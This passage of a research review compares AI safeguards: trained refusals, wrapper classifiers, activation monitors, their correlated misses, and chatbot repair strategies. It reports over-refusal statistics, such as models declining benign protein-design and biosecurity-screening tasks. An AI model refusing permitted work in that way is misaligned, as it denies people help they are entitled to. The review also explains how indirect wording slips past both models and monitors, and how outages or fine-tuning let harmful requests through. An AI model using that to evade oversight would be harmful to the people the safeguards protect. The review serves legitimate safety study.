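Under the new reward, o3's technical answer would score badly on safety, and its bare refusal would score badly on helpfulness. GPT-5's reply is more helpful than a bare refusal because it offers alternatives, but it is still a partial refusal. It withholds the figures, so the technician has to get them elsewhere. The example includes GPT-5's reply to only one of the two wordings, so it doesn't show whether the model would have treated the other the same way.

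### What OpenAI compared

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were released products that also differed in data, design and general ability. Each model generated four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts taken from ChatGPT. An automated grader marked each reply as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

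In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit acts. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

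Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring scale, which gives a hard refusal 1 and a reply that adds safety education 2, whether or not the user wanted that education. As a more independent check, three to five human reviewers compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgement | Controlled, hard refusals | Controlled, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
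|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence about the training method, and it mainly shows more useful replies at about the same level of safety.

The unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automated grader rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's.

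*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also trains models to explain their refusals and suggest safer options. Its own method keeps the model's decision to refuse but makes the refusal more constructive.

### What a trained model can do that fixed text cannot

Unlike a canned response, a model's reply can draw on the whole conversation. If the person asking about cleaning products adds that they have already mixed two and their eyes sting, the model can tell them to get into fresh air and call for help. If someone asks how to get rid of a gas smell, the model can ask whether they mean a possible leak in the kitchen or petrol on a car seat, whereas a canned response could only be a request to rephrase.

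Models can also give reasons and partial answers, which users tend to prefer to a flat refusal. Li and colleagues found that 70 percent of the refusals they collected gave an ethical reason and 23 percent gave none. The models offered an alternative or a change of topic in 55 percent of refusals and supplied substantive, safer help straight away in 39 percent. They expressed more sympathy when a prompt concerned suicide or self-harm.

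These abilities depend on how a model is trained. GPT-4o, one of the older models in the study, gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals and often used nearly the same wording, so its users saw something close to a canned response.

Using context can also go wrong. When asked for instructions for a knife attack, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. That advice might help some users but insult someone writing a thriller. The model also cannot check a claim such as "I'm a nurse". The effect of its training can weaken over a long conversation.

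### Refusals that depend on wording or chance

Researchers first measured over-refusal with harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The XSTest benchmark has 250 such prompts, including questions about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench later took the same approach with 80,000 prompts.

Current models rarely make the simplest of these mistakes. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the models had little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal tests. A good result on those tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle harder material such as professional biology, where some models still refuse most harmless requests.

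The studies that Jordan reviews suggest why wording has so much influence. According to them, refusal depends largely on a single direction, or pattern, in a model's activations, and the model represents the harmfulness of a request separately. A phrase can therefore make a refusal more likely without changing the model's estimate of harm. Safety training also acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has begun to answer tends to continue.

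In these tests, a classifier rather than the model may have stopped a prompt. Jordan counted classifier blocks separately from refusals the model wrote. Combining the two would overstate how often the model itself refuses.

The same prompt can produce different results because a chatbot normally picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. Jordan took the prompts that models had refused, left out the plainly harmful ones, and sent the rest four more times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts were refused on some of the new tries but not on others. A benchmark that sends each prompt only once would miss this variation.

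### Large differences between models

Some of the widest differences appear in biology. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The task stayed the same, but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. They sent each version to 19 models five times. These are the refusal rates for seven of the models:

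| Model | Benign target | Borderline target | Dual-use target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

A model can refuse often without being able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Kimi refused nearly everything, and GPT-5.5 refused benign tasks slightly more often than borderline ones. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model makes the distinction by subtracting its refusal rate on benign tasks from its refusal rate on dual-use tasks. A perfect score is 1. Grok scores 0.79, Opus 4.7 scores 0.23 and Kimi scores 0.04.

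This measure assumes that a model should refuse every dual-use task, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96 percent of the time on 15 separate prompts that Weidener and colleagues wrote to have no legitimate framing. Its low refusal rate on the dual-use tasks may therefore reflect a more permissive policy on research rather than a failure to recognise danger.

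The refusal rate on benign prompts more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, while the rate on dual-use prompts was already 100 percent. Weidener and colleagues attribute the rates for Anthropic's models to the whole service, including any filters around the model, rather than to the model's training alone. Of these refusals, 99.8 percent had the same reason code, and every refusal on the 15 clearly harmful prompts was returned as a content-filter block.

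They also tried four other system prompts on five models. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Claude's smaller changes would make sense if a classifier made most of the decisions, since its output need not depend on how a developer words the model's instructions. For the other three models, a change in the instructions could outweigh much of their training on refusals.

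OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows that models from one company can also differ in how often they refuse. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, the combined rate of refusals and safe completions was 30 percent for GPT-5.2-Thinking and 0.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model from the same generation. It was 6 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex and 8.3 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI describes these replies as refusals and safe completions rather than blocks, which suggests that the differences come from the models. When the company assesses how dangerous a model's knowledge could be, it counts these replies as correct answers so that refusals don't lower the model's score.

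### Refusals in a biosecurity screening study

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, tested whether language models could screen protein sequences for hazards. They gave three Claude models 844 sequences, made up of 482 known toxins, which stood in for more dangerous agents, and 362 harmless controls. Each model was supposed to allow, flag or refuse the sequence. Often it declined to assess the sequence at all:

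| Model | Harmless sequences declined | Toxin sequences declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 of 362 (37.6%) | 399 of 482 (82.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 of 362 (6.6%) | 368 of 482 (76.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 362 (0%) | 0 of 482 (0%) |

Haiku also approved all 482 toxins, so its zero does not show good judgement. The harmless column may understate over-refusal by the other two models, because the researchers had asked for a safety check, which is a legitimate request even when the sequence is a toxin.

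The 37.6 and 6.6 percent are refusal rates for the service as a whole, and the study doesn't establish how much of each was due to the models' training rather than Anthropic's classifiers. The scoring software looked for phrases such as "I can't help" in replies that contained no structured verdict. That method suits refusals written by a model, since a classifier's block can arrive with no text. But Ali and colleagues sorted outcomes into refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers, with no separate category for blocks. In an earlier run, they recorded that the provider's usage-policy filter had blocked the requests to Opus 4.8.

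The rates may not be stable either. The researchers sent each query once, and they warn that identical queries can return different verdicts. In a separate test on 200 of the same sequences, Opus 4.8 declined 18 of 100 harmless ones. In the full run, it declined only 24 of 362 harmless sequences, which included those 100. Either the smaller set happened to contain most of the harmless sequences that trigger refusals, or the service behaved differently in the two tests.

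## How much harm does each layer stop, alone and together?

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI Research added each kind of safeguard to the same chatbot and compared how often it still gave offensive replies. They started from BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion weights that had learned to chat largely from Reddit conversations. Safety in this study meant avoiding offensive language, not withholding dangerous knowledge.

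### The first direct comparison

In the interface-level design, a classifier checked the user's and the chatbot's messages, and the software sent a canned reply whenever the classifier flagged one. One version of the reply apologised for not knowing what to say. Another suggested a new topic, chosen at random from a list of 1,087 that included Cheetos and the singer Gary Numan.

The model-level design used a classifier only to prepare the training data. Whenever the classifier flagged the last message in a training conversation, or the reply to it, the researchers replaced the reply with one of the fixed texts. In one example, someone writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original reply is hateful too. The replacement offers to talk about Party City, a chain of shops. The researchers trained the model on the edited conversations and ran it without a classifier.

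Xu and colleagues tested each system on 180 conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive. Each system wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. The researchers also counted how often each system changed the subject when people chatted with it normally, where most such changes were presumably unnecessary.

| System | Acceptable replies to provocation | Changes of subject in normal chat |
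|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguard | 55.0% | – |
| Model with a safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Model with a classifier also trained on provocative conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |
| Safe replies trained in, starting from the finished chatbot | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| The same, with training data labelled by a second classifier | 78.3% | 0.5% |
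| Safe replies trained in from the start | 68.3% | 0.0% |

Wrapping the model in a separate classifier worked better than using a classifier to produce training data, even when both designs used the same classifier. The basic safety classifier brought the model to 87.2 percent as a wrapper but only to 75.6 percent as a source of training data. The second classifier brought it to 83.9 and 78.3 percent, respectively, a gap of about ten conversations that could be due to chance.

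Neither design clearly made the chatbot duller. When judges were asked which chatbot they would rather have a long conversation with, 45 percent chose the version with the safety classifier over the bare model, and 47 percent chose the version with the improved classifier. Neither result differed significantly from an even split. Models trained to change the subject did about as well, but one trained to give the bland apology won only 40 percent of its comparisons, significantly less than half.

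The trained-in model had a near-zero rate of needless fallbacks only in polite conversation. When it continued Reddit threads, the version that reached 75.6 percent changed the subject 66 percent of the time, and the version trained from the start did so 97 percent of the time. A standard classifier rated only 16.5 percent of the human replies in that data as unsafe. Many of the changes of subject were probably mistakes, though not all, because some of the messages being answered were offensive.

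Xu and colleagues could adjust this caution by changing how often the model saw edited examples in training. When it saw them a third as often as in the chosen setting, the model changed the subject in 29 percent of Reddit threads rather than 66 percent, but the share of its replies that the standard classifier flagged rose from 0.9 to 3.3 percent. A wrapper's threshold controls the same trade-off, but here each new setting requires another round of training.

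These figures are weak evidence of how the layers compare today, because the model with trained-in safety learned only to imitate two fixed texts. Current models also learn from preferences and written policies, and many can give safe completions.

### Who can remove a safeguard

Xu and colleagues saw advantages in both designs. Developers can improve a separate classifier without retraining the chatbot, which is how the team raised the score from 87.2 to 94.4 percent. But a second model needs more computing power and makes the system harder to share. Anyone who downloads an openly released model can also leave the classifier out. The researchers therefore hoped that a single model would eventually recognise when its own words were unsafe.

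How easily someone can remove a wrapper depends on who runs it. Claude and ChatGPT run on servers their companies control, so users can't switch off the classifiers. Meta publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, along with a safety classifier called Llama Guard, so developers who run a model can choose whether to run the classifier.

Trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, so nobody can leave them out by accident. But anyone who has the weights can weaken the refusals with further training, so in an openly released model they mainly protect against careless use. On a hosted service, the company controls both the model's refusals and the interface-level fallbacks.

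### Monitors of a model's activations against its own refusals

A newer study, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), examined whether monitors inside modern models detect harm better than the models' refusals do. These monitors read the model's activations, as the probes at Anthropic and Google do. The study tested 38 monitors on 15 open models with up to 32 billion weights. The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, most of them reworded so that harmful requests looked innocent or harmless ones looked alarming.

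A monitor can catch more harm simply by flagging more of everything. To make the comparison fair, Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. For the median model, this was 4.5 percent, or about 24 prompts. They then counted the harmful prompts that each detector caught:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught, median |
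|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, reading the end of the user's request | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, reading the end of the user's request | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, reading just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier | 39.5% |
| Jev, a separate commercial model | 66.8% |

Latent Guard is a published method that compares a model's activations with the averages for known harmful and known harmless requests. When it used activations from the end of the user's request, it did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. The linear probe and a simple text-only classifier, both trained on the same 4,000 labelled examples, did about as well as the refusals.

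Latent Guard caught more when it read the activations just before the reply, but at that point it was mostly detecting the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score based only on the prompt gets 0 on their measure because it can't match both models' decisions. The model's own probability of starting with a refusal got 0.49. Latent Guard got 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply.

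Such a monitor can outperform the refusals because it also detects cases in which the model almost refused. But it offers little protection when the model has no tendency to refuse, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

Some of its advantage also comes from how the study counted refusals. The software searched for set refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as an answer. In an audit of 135 harmful prompts counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, toned-down answers or refusals in different words.

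The main finding does not extend to the external classifiers that companies put around their models. The study included two separate detectors, and both did better overall than the models' refusals. Llama Guard 3 did better than the refusals in nine models and worse in two, while Jev did better in all 15. Jev reads the prompt alongside a written definition of harm, which is closer to how a company's own classifier works, but each check requires a call to an outside service.

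The result doesn't settle how useful companies' probes are either, because Mishra and colleagues tested monitors that read a single position in the text. Anthropic's and Google's probes combine scores from many tokens, target particular dangers and run at much lower false alarm rates on ordinary traffic.

### What a second layer adds

A wrapper normally works alongside the model's refusals, so it helps only when it catches harmful prompts that the model would have answered. In the same study, Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, caught 18 percent of those prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 19 percent and Jev caught 52 percent.

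At these median rates, the model's refusals alone would stop 32 percent of the harmful prompts. With Llama Guard 3 they would stop about 45 percent, and with Jev about 67 percent. The combined false alarm rate would be between 4.5 and 9 percent, depending on how often both layers blocked the same harmless prompts. Actual harm would fall by less, since many of the "answers" gave no harmful help.

Published results can hide how little a guardrail, or external safety check, contributes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two guardrails that looked almost equally effective on one model. With the first, all 100 harmful requests ended in a refusal, and with the second, 91 did. The first guardrail produced 99 of those refusals itself, while the model produced all 91 of the refusals recorded with the second. Researchers can separate the two sources without extra work, because a guardrail's block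 replaces the model's reply and no refusal counts twice.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the overlap directly. The study worded each of 647 harmful requests at different levels of bluntness without changing its aim. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. Each classifier's threshold let it flag 1 percent of ordinary harmless messages.

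We can use Karne's figures for the indirect versions to calculate how many requests would get past both the model and a classifier, and how many would if the two layers' mistakes were unrelated. The model alone let through 52.6 percent.

| Classifier added to the model | Let through if mistakes were unrelated | Actually let through |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard | 32% | 39% |
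| WildGuard | 24% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 22% | 24% |

All four classifiers stopped some requests that the model would have answered, but fewer than their overall detection rates suggest. This was clearest for Llama Guard 3, which caught 26 percent of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 4 percent of those the model answered, so it mostly duplicated the model's refusals.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

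The case for stacking safeguards often rests on multiplication. If each of two layers misses 10 percent of harmful messages, and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that check the same input:

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √( m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) )

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the shares of harmful messages that each layer misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It equals 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both layers always miss the same messages. With a miss rate of 10 percent each and a correlation of 0.5:

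0.01 + 0.5 × √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055

If each layer alone misses 10 percent of harmful messages, the first misses 100 out of 1,000. The second catches 90 of those if the two layers' errors are independent, 45 if the correlation is 0.5, and none if it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the two layers together miss 5.5 percent of harmful messages, more than five times as many as with independent errors. The second layer still helps in that case, but much less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

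A correlation of this size is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 percent of cases. Both missed it in 5.2 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

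Pairing one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of the action, worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent of dangerous actions. Together, the rules and the judge missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. However, both checked actions rather than chat messages, and the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a set they had not been designed for.

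The 2020 chatbot results show a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues' percentages convert to 81 unacceptable replies out of 180 for the bare model. The basic safety classifier alone left 23 of these, and the topic classifier alone left 48. If their errors on those 81 cases were independent, the two together would leave 23 × 48 / 81, or about 14, which is the number observed. With the improved safety classifier, the calculated and observed numbers are both 6.

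One classifier looked for offensive language and the other for subjects such as politics and drugs, which may explain why their errors overlapped so little. The numbers are small, however, and adding the topic classifier to the improved safety classifier also raised the rate of subject changes in normal chat from 0.3 to 4.8 percent.

None of these calculations gives a safe upper limit when someone is trying to get past the safeguards. An attacker can look for weaknesses that the layers share, and a safeguard that stops one kind of attack may fail against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a classifier cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74 to 3 percent but let through 19 percent of attempts of a second kind.

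### False positives add up

When either layer can block a message, a legitimate user has to get past both. If each wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate messages, and these errors are independent, the share blocked is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or about 2 percent

Ten independent layers that each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless messages would together block 9.6 percent. Correlation helps here, because two layers that wrongly block the same messages affect fewer users. At a correlation of 0.5, two layers would block about 1.5 percent. Karne paired up seven monitors, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent, and the pairs had combined rates of 1.5 to 1.9 percent.

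Rates for single layers can also underestimate how often a complete system refuses harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards and predicted from each one's results alone that the stack would refuse 60 percent of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83 percent. This may be because some safeguards alter the prompt, so a later layer receives a different input than it did when tested alone.

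A fair test of stacking must keep the total number of false positives fixed. Karne did this with 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The best single monitor missed 153. When either monitor in a pair could block a request, and the pair could flag only 1 percent of harmless messages, the best pair missed 163. Each monitor needed a stricter threshold to stay within the shared limit, which lost more catches than the second monitor added. All seven together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores worked better than the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs.

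Developers can also require two layers to agree before anything is blocked, as the cascades at Anthropic and Google do for many messages. This reverses the trade-off. The following figures assume that each layer misses 10 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate ones:

| Outcome | Either layer can block | Both layers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
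| Harmful messages missed, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Legitimate messages blocked, independent errors | 2% | 0.01% |
| Legitimate messages blocked, correlation 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

A wrapper and a model's own refusals always combine in the first way, because either can stop the answer. The less precise layer then causes most of the false positives. If a wrapper wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of messages and the model wrongly refuses 1 percent, about 1.05 percent are wrongly stopped in total. A wrapper that made no mistakes would only lower that to 1 percent.

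### Why layers make the same mistakes

Some messages are hard to judge, and two well-designed safeguards may both fail on them. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 percent of the overlap between judges, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined. The rest could come from something the judges have in common, but the data can't establish that.

Shared training data is a likely cause of correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Its possible explanations include overlapping training data, since all large language models learn from much of the same public internet, as well as similar post-training and similar designs. Forecasting is a different task from detecting harm, but the result suggests that buying a classifier from another company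 doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Choosing a closely related model is probably riskier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they share a developer or basic design. More accurate models also overlapped more in their errors. Because Anthropic's final classifier is itself a small Claude model, it may make some of the same mistakes as the models it protects, although this evidence doesn't show how many.

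Because Xu and colleagues used a classifier to edit the training data for their trained-in chatbot, the chatbot and the classifier shared errors. If the classifier missed an offensive message, the original reply stayed in the data and the chatbot learned to imitate it. Putting the same classifier around the chatbot could catch cases where the training had not worked, but it couldn't correct the classifier's own mistakes.

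Karne's results point to a particular shared cue. Both the model and the monitors treated blunt wording as a sign of harm, so both tended to miss the same request in milder language. Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard to see whether different data could break the link. The results below are for new requests that the model answered in indirect wording, with each classifier's threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary messages:

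| Training data added | Harmful requests caught | Harmless indirect requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in several wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in several wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

When only the harmful examples used indirect wording, the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples in the same styles largely fixed this. The third version still wrongly flagged 9.4 percent of harmless questions containing words such as "kill", compared with 0.4 percent before retraining. Developers who want a second layer to catch what the first misses may therefore need to train it on those misses, then check for new false positives.

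### When the check is unavailable

A separate classifier can also crash, time out or receive more traffic than it can handle. The wrapper then has to act without a score, either letting the message through (*failing open*) or blocking it (*failing closed*).

If the check is unavailable for 0.1 percent of messages, a wrapper that fails closed would block about 1,000 in every million, nearly all of them legitimate. This is twice the total refusal rate of Anthropic's finished system, so a fairly rare fault could cause more wrongful blocks than the classifier does.

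If a wrapper fails open, messages still reach the model when the safety check is down, and only the model's training can stop the harmful ones. Suppose the check fails on one message in a thousand and 100 in every million messages are harmful. On average, one message in every ten million would then be harmful and skip the check, and the model might still refuse it. But this average understates the risk from determined users, because outages tend to come in stretches and someone who notices one can send many harmful requests before it ends.

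Whether a check should fail closed or fail open depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Failing closed makes sense for a check that blocks help with biological weapons, where a single miss could be catastrophic. For mild rudeness, failing open is usually reasonable, since blocking a whole service would do more harm than a few unpleasant replies. The quality of the model's own refusals also matters, because they are the only protection left when the wrapper fails open.

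Developers also have options between these two. The wrapper can wait briefly and try again, or send the message to a weaker fallback model. It can also keep ordinary conversation running but switch off riskier features, such as running code. Each option needs testing under heavy load, because a fault that disables the classifier may also disable the fallback model.

Software can also fail open by accident. A program that looks only for the label "blocked" will continue when the filter's result is missing. Microsoft advises developers who use its hosted OpenAI models to check both whether the filter stopped the reply and whether the filter's result contains an error. A wrapper should therefore record "passed", "blocked" and "not checked" as separate outcomes, and its developers should decide how it responds to each.

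## What do people do when a chatbot misunderstands them?

Most people try again by repeating the message, rephrasing it or leaving something out, while some give up. These habits come from talking to other people, who usually help clear up the misunderstanding. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) draws on two theories of human conversation to explain why the same habits often fail with software.

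The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described conversation as *grounding*, a joint effort to build shared knowledge. A speaker looks for evidence that the listener has understood, such as a sensible reply. If there is none, the speaker may start a repair. Every repair takes effort, though correcting one word takes less than composing a new sentence, and some corrections also make one person look at fault.

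Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks, who studied everyday talk, distinguished the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. Suppose you mention lunch with Marc and a friend asks, "With whom?" The friend has started the repair, and you complete it by repeating the name. The researchers found that people prefer to correct their own words, even when someone else points out the problem.

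### Why "Sorry, I didn't get that" is hard to act on

A listener who says "I missed the last word" instead of "Huh?" saves the speaker from repeating the whole sentence. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch (2022), in *Designing Effective Conversational Repair Strategies for Chatbots*, relate this to the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people try to minimise the total work a conversation takes.

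When a chatbot replies "Sorry, I didn't get that", the user knows that something went wrong but has to guess the cause, and the right repair depends on the cause. If a door slammed during a phone call, the caller only has to repeat the sentence. If the software doesn't know the word "erase", repeating it will fail, but "cancel" may work. If the chatbot has no answer on the subject, rewording the question won't help.

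Reinkemeier and Gnewuch studied 21,736 messages to an insurance company's chatbots. About 26 percent of the messages, 5,668 in all, led to a breakdown. They grouped these by features such as length and the share of unknown words:

| Type of message | Share of breakdowns | Average length | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborated | 13% | 22 words | Background details obscure the question |
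| Specific | 33% | 11 words | The question is probably outside the chatbot's scope |
| Brief | 44% | 4 words | The words are familiar but lack context |
| Cryptic | 9% | 2 words | Serious misspellings or another language |

When a chatbot asks users to rephrase, it doesn't tell them how to change the message. Users should shorten an elaborated message and add to a brief one. Rephrasing probably wouldn't help with the specific messages, which are a third of the total.

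Reinkemeier and Gnewuch propose that a chatbot should identify the type of breakdown and then give matching advice, such as "Please try again with only a few keywords". By 2022 they had built a classifier to identify the type but had not yet tested the advice on users. They also sent a standard set of messages to 42 other banking and insurance chatbots and found that generic error messages were common.

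Users sometimes have to repair sentences that the system has already interpreted correctly. RoomLine, the telephone booking system described earlier, discarded any interpretation with a low confidence score. Bohus and Rudnicky found that about 40 percent of the discarded interpretations were correct.

### What people say they prefer

Ashktorab and colleagues asked people to choose between chatbots that handled the same breakdown differently. In one scenario, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot's best guess is that the customer wants to add a new card. The researchers compared eight responses:

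| Response | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Top response | Acts on its best guess without showing any doubt |
| Repeat | Admits the problem and repeats its opening prompt |
| Confirmation | Asks whether its best guess is right |
| Options | Lists several likely requests and "none of the above" |
| Defer | Passes the customer to a person |
| Keyword highlight | Marks the words in the message that led to its guess |
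| Keyword confirmation | Shows those words and asks whether the guess is right |
| Out-of-vocabulary explanation | Marks the words it could not interpret |

In every script, the customer then sent the same clearer request, which worked in half of the scripts and failed in the rest. Versions about shopping and travel brought the total to 48 scripts. Participants read two scripts that differed only in the chatbot's response, chose the chatbot they preferred and explained why. After removing 137 people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 203 participants and 1,624 comparisons.

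They ranked the responses with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a score *s* that best accounts for all the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / ( s(A) + s(B) )

If A's score is twice B's, for example, the model predicts that people will choose A two times out of three.

Participants preferred options to each of the other seven responses by a statistically significant margin. They liked having less to type and valued "none of the above" as a way out. Options remained popular even when the repair failed. One participant would rather the exchange ended quickly than be strung along.

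The three explanations also ranked well, but the evidence is strong only for marking the words that the chatbot could not interpret, which significantly outperformed five other responses. Neither keyword response was significantly better than any alternative after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants said explanations helped them rephrase and taught them how to talk to the chatbot. Some disliked the look of the highlighting or mistook the marked words for links.

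In human conversation, by contrast, people would rather correct themselves. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people worry less about who is at fault when the listener is a machine. Clicking an option is also easier than composing a new sentence.

People ranked handing the customer to a person last when the second attempt worked, but second when it failed. In contrast, the odds of someone preferring a simple repeat of the prompt were about four times as high when the repair succeeded, by our calculation from the published coefficients. People seem to tolerate a simple response to a small problem but want more help if the trouble continues.

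The scripts fixed the outcome in advance, so the study can't show which response solves more problems. A real list of options may not include the request the user meant, but no participant saw such a list.

### Preferences in customer service

In *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns in customer service*, Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023) first analysed 100 real conversations between Dutch-speaking travellers and a public transport company's chatbot. They found breakdowns in 69 of them, and the chatbot made 117 attempts to repair these breakdowns. It offered or made a transfer to a person 57 times and asked the traveller to repeat or rephrase 31 times. It offered options, the favourite strategy in the earlier study, only 8 times.

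They then showed 150 people screenshots of invented conversations. Each person saw all three of these repairs and rated them on scales from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Repeat | Options | Transfer to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the repair | 5.51 | 5.61 | 5.73 |
| Trust in the chatbot | 5.02 | 5.28 | 5.57 |
| Attitude to the company | 4.81 | 5.12 | 5.62 |
| Ranked first | 17% | 42% | 41% |

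The differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. The differences in trust were significant but disappeared when the analysis accounted for age, so the result for attitude to the company is more reliable. In written comments, some participants complained that requests to rephrase could go on endlessly. Others noted that waiting for a staff member is slow and that a list may leave out the right answer.

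Braggaar and colleagues also tested whether different errors call for different repairs. One group saw a customer give too much information, another saw a customer give too little, and a third saw a question the chatbot could not answer. Neither the type of error nor its combination with the repair made a significant difference to the ratings.

This doesn't refute Reinkemeier and Gnewuch's proposal to match the repair to the cause. Every invented conversation ended with the request resolved, so participants never saw an unsuitable repair fail. Each type of error also appeared with a different customer request, so it's hard to separate the effect of the error from the effect of the topic.

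### What gets a conversation back on track

In Bohus and Rudnicky's study, RoomLine chose at random among its ten responses to a non-understanding for one group of callers. The researchers counted a recovery if the system correctly understood what the caller said next.

| RoomLine's response | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Give full help, including what the caller can say | 58.5% |
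| Briefly list what the caller can say | 56.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Explain the question and list what the caller can say | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Ask the question again in more detail | 37.7% |
| Say only that it may not have understood | 35.7% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The bare notice, the spoken form of "Sorry, I didn't get that", did about as well as silence. The top three clearly did better than the bottom four, but the differences within each group were too small to be reliable.

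This measure favors moving on because it counts only whether the system understood the next turn. If RoomLine failed to determine whether a caller wanted a large or small room, it could propose a particular room and ask for a yes or no, and the caller might still get a suitable room. But a customer with a single question about a bill would gain nothing from moving on to a different question.

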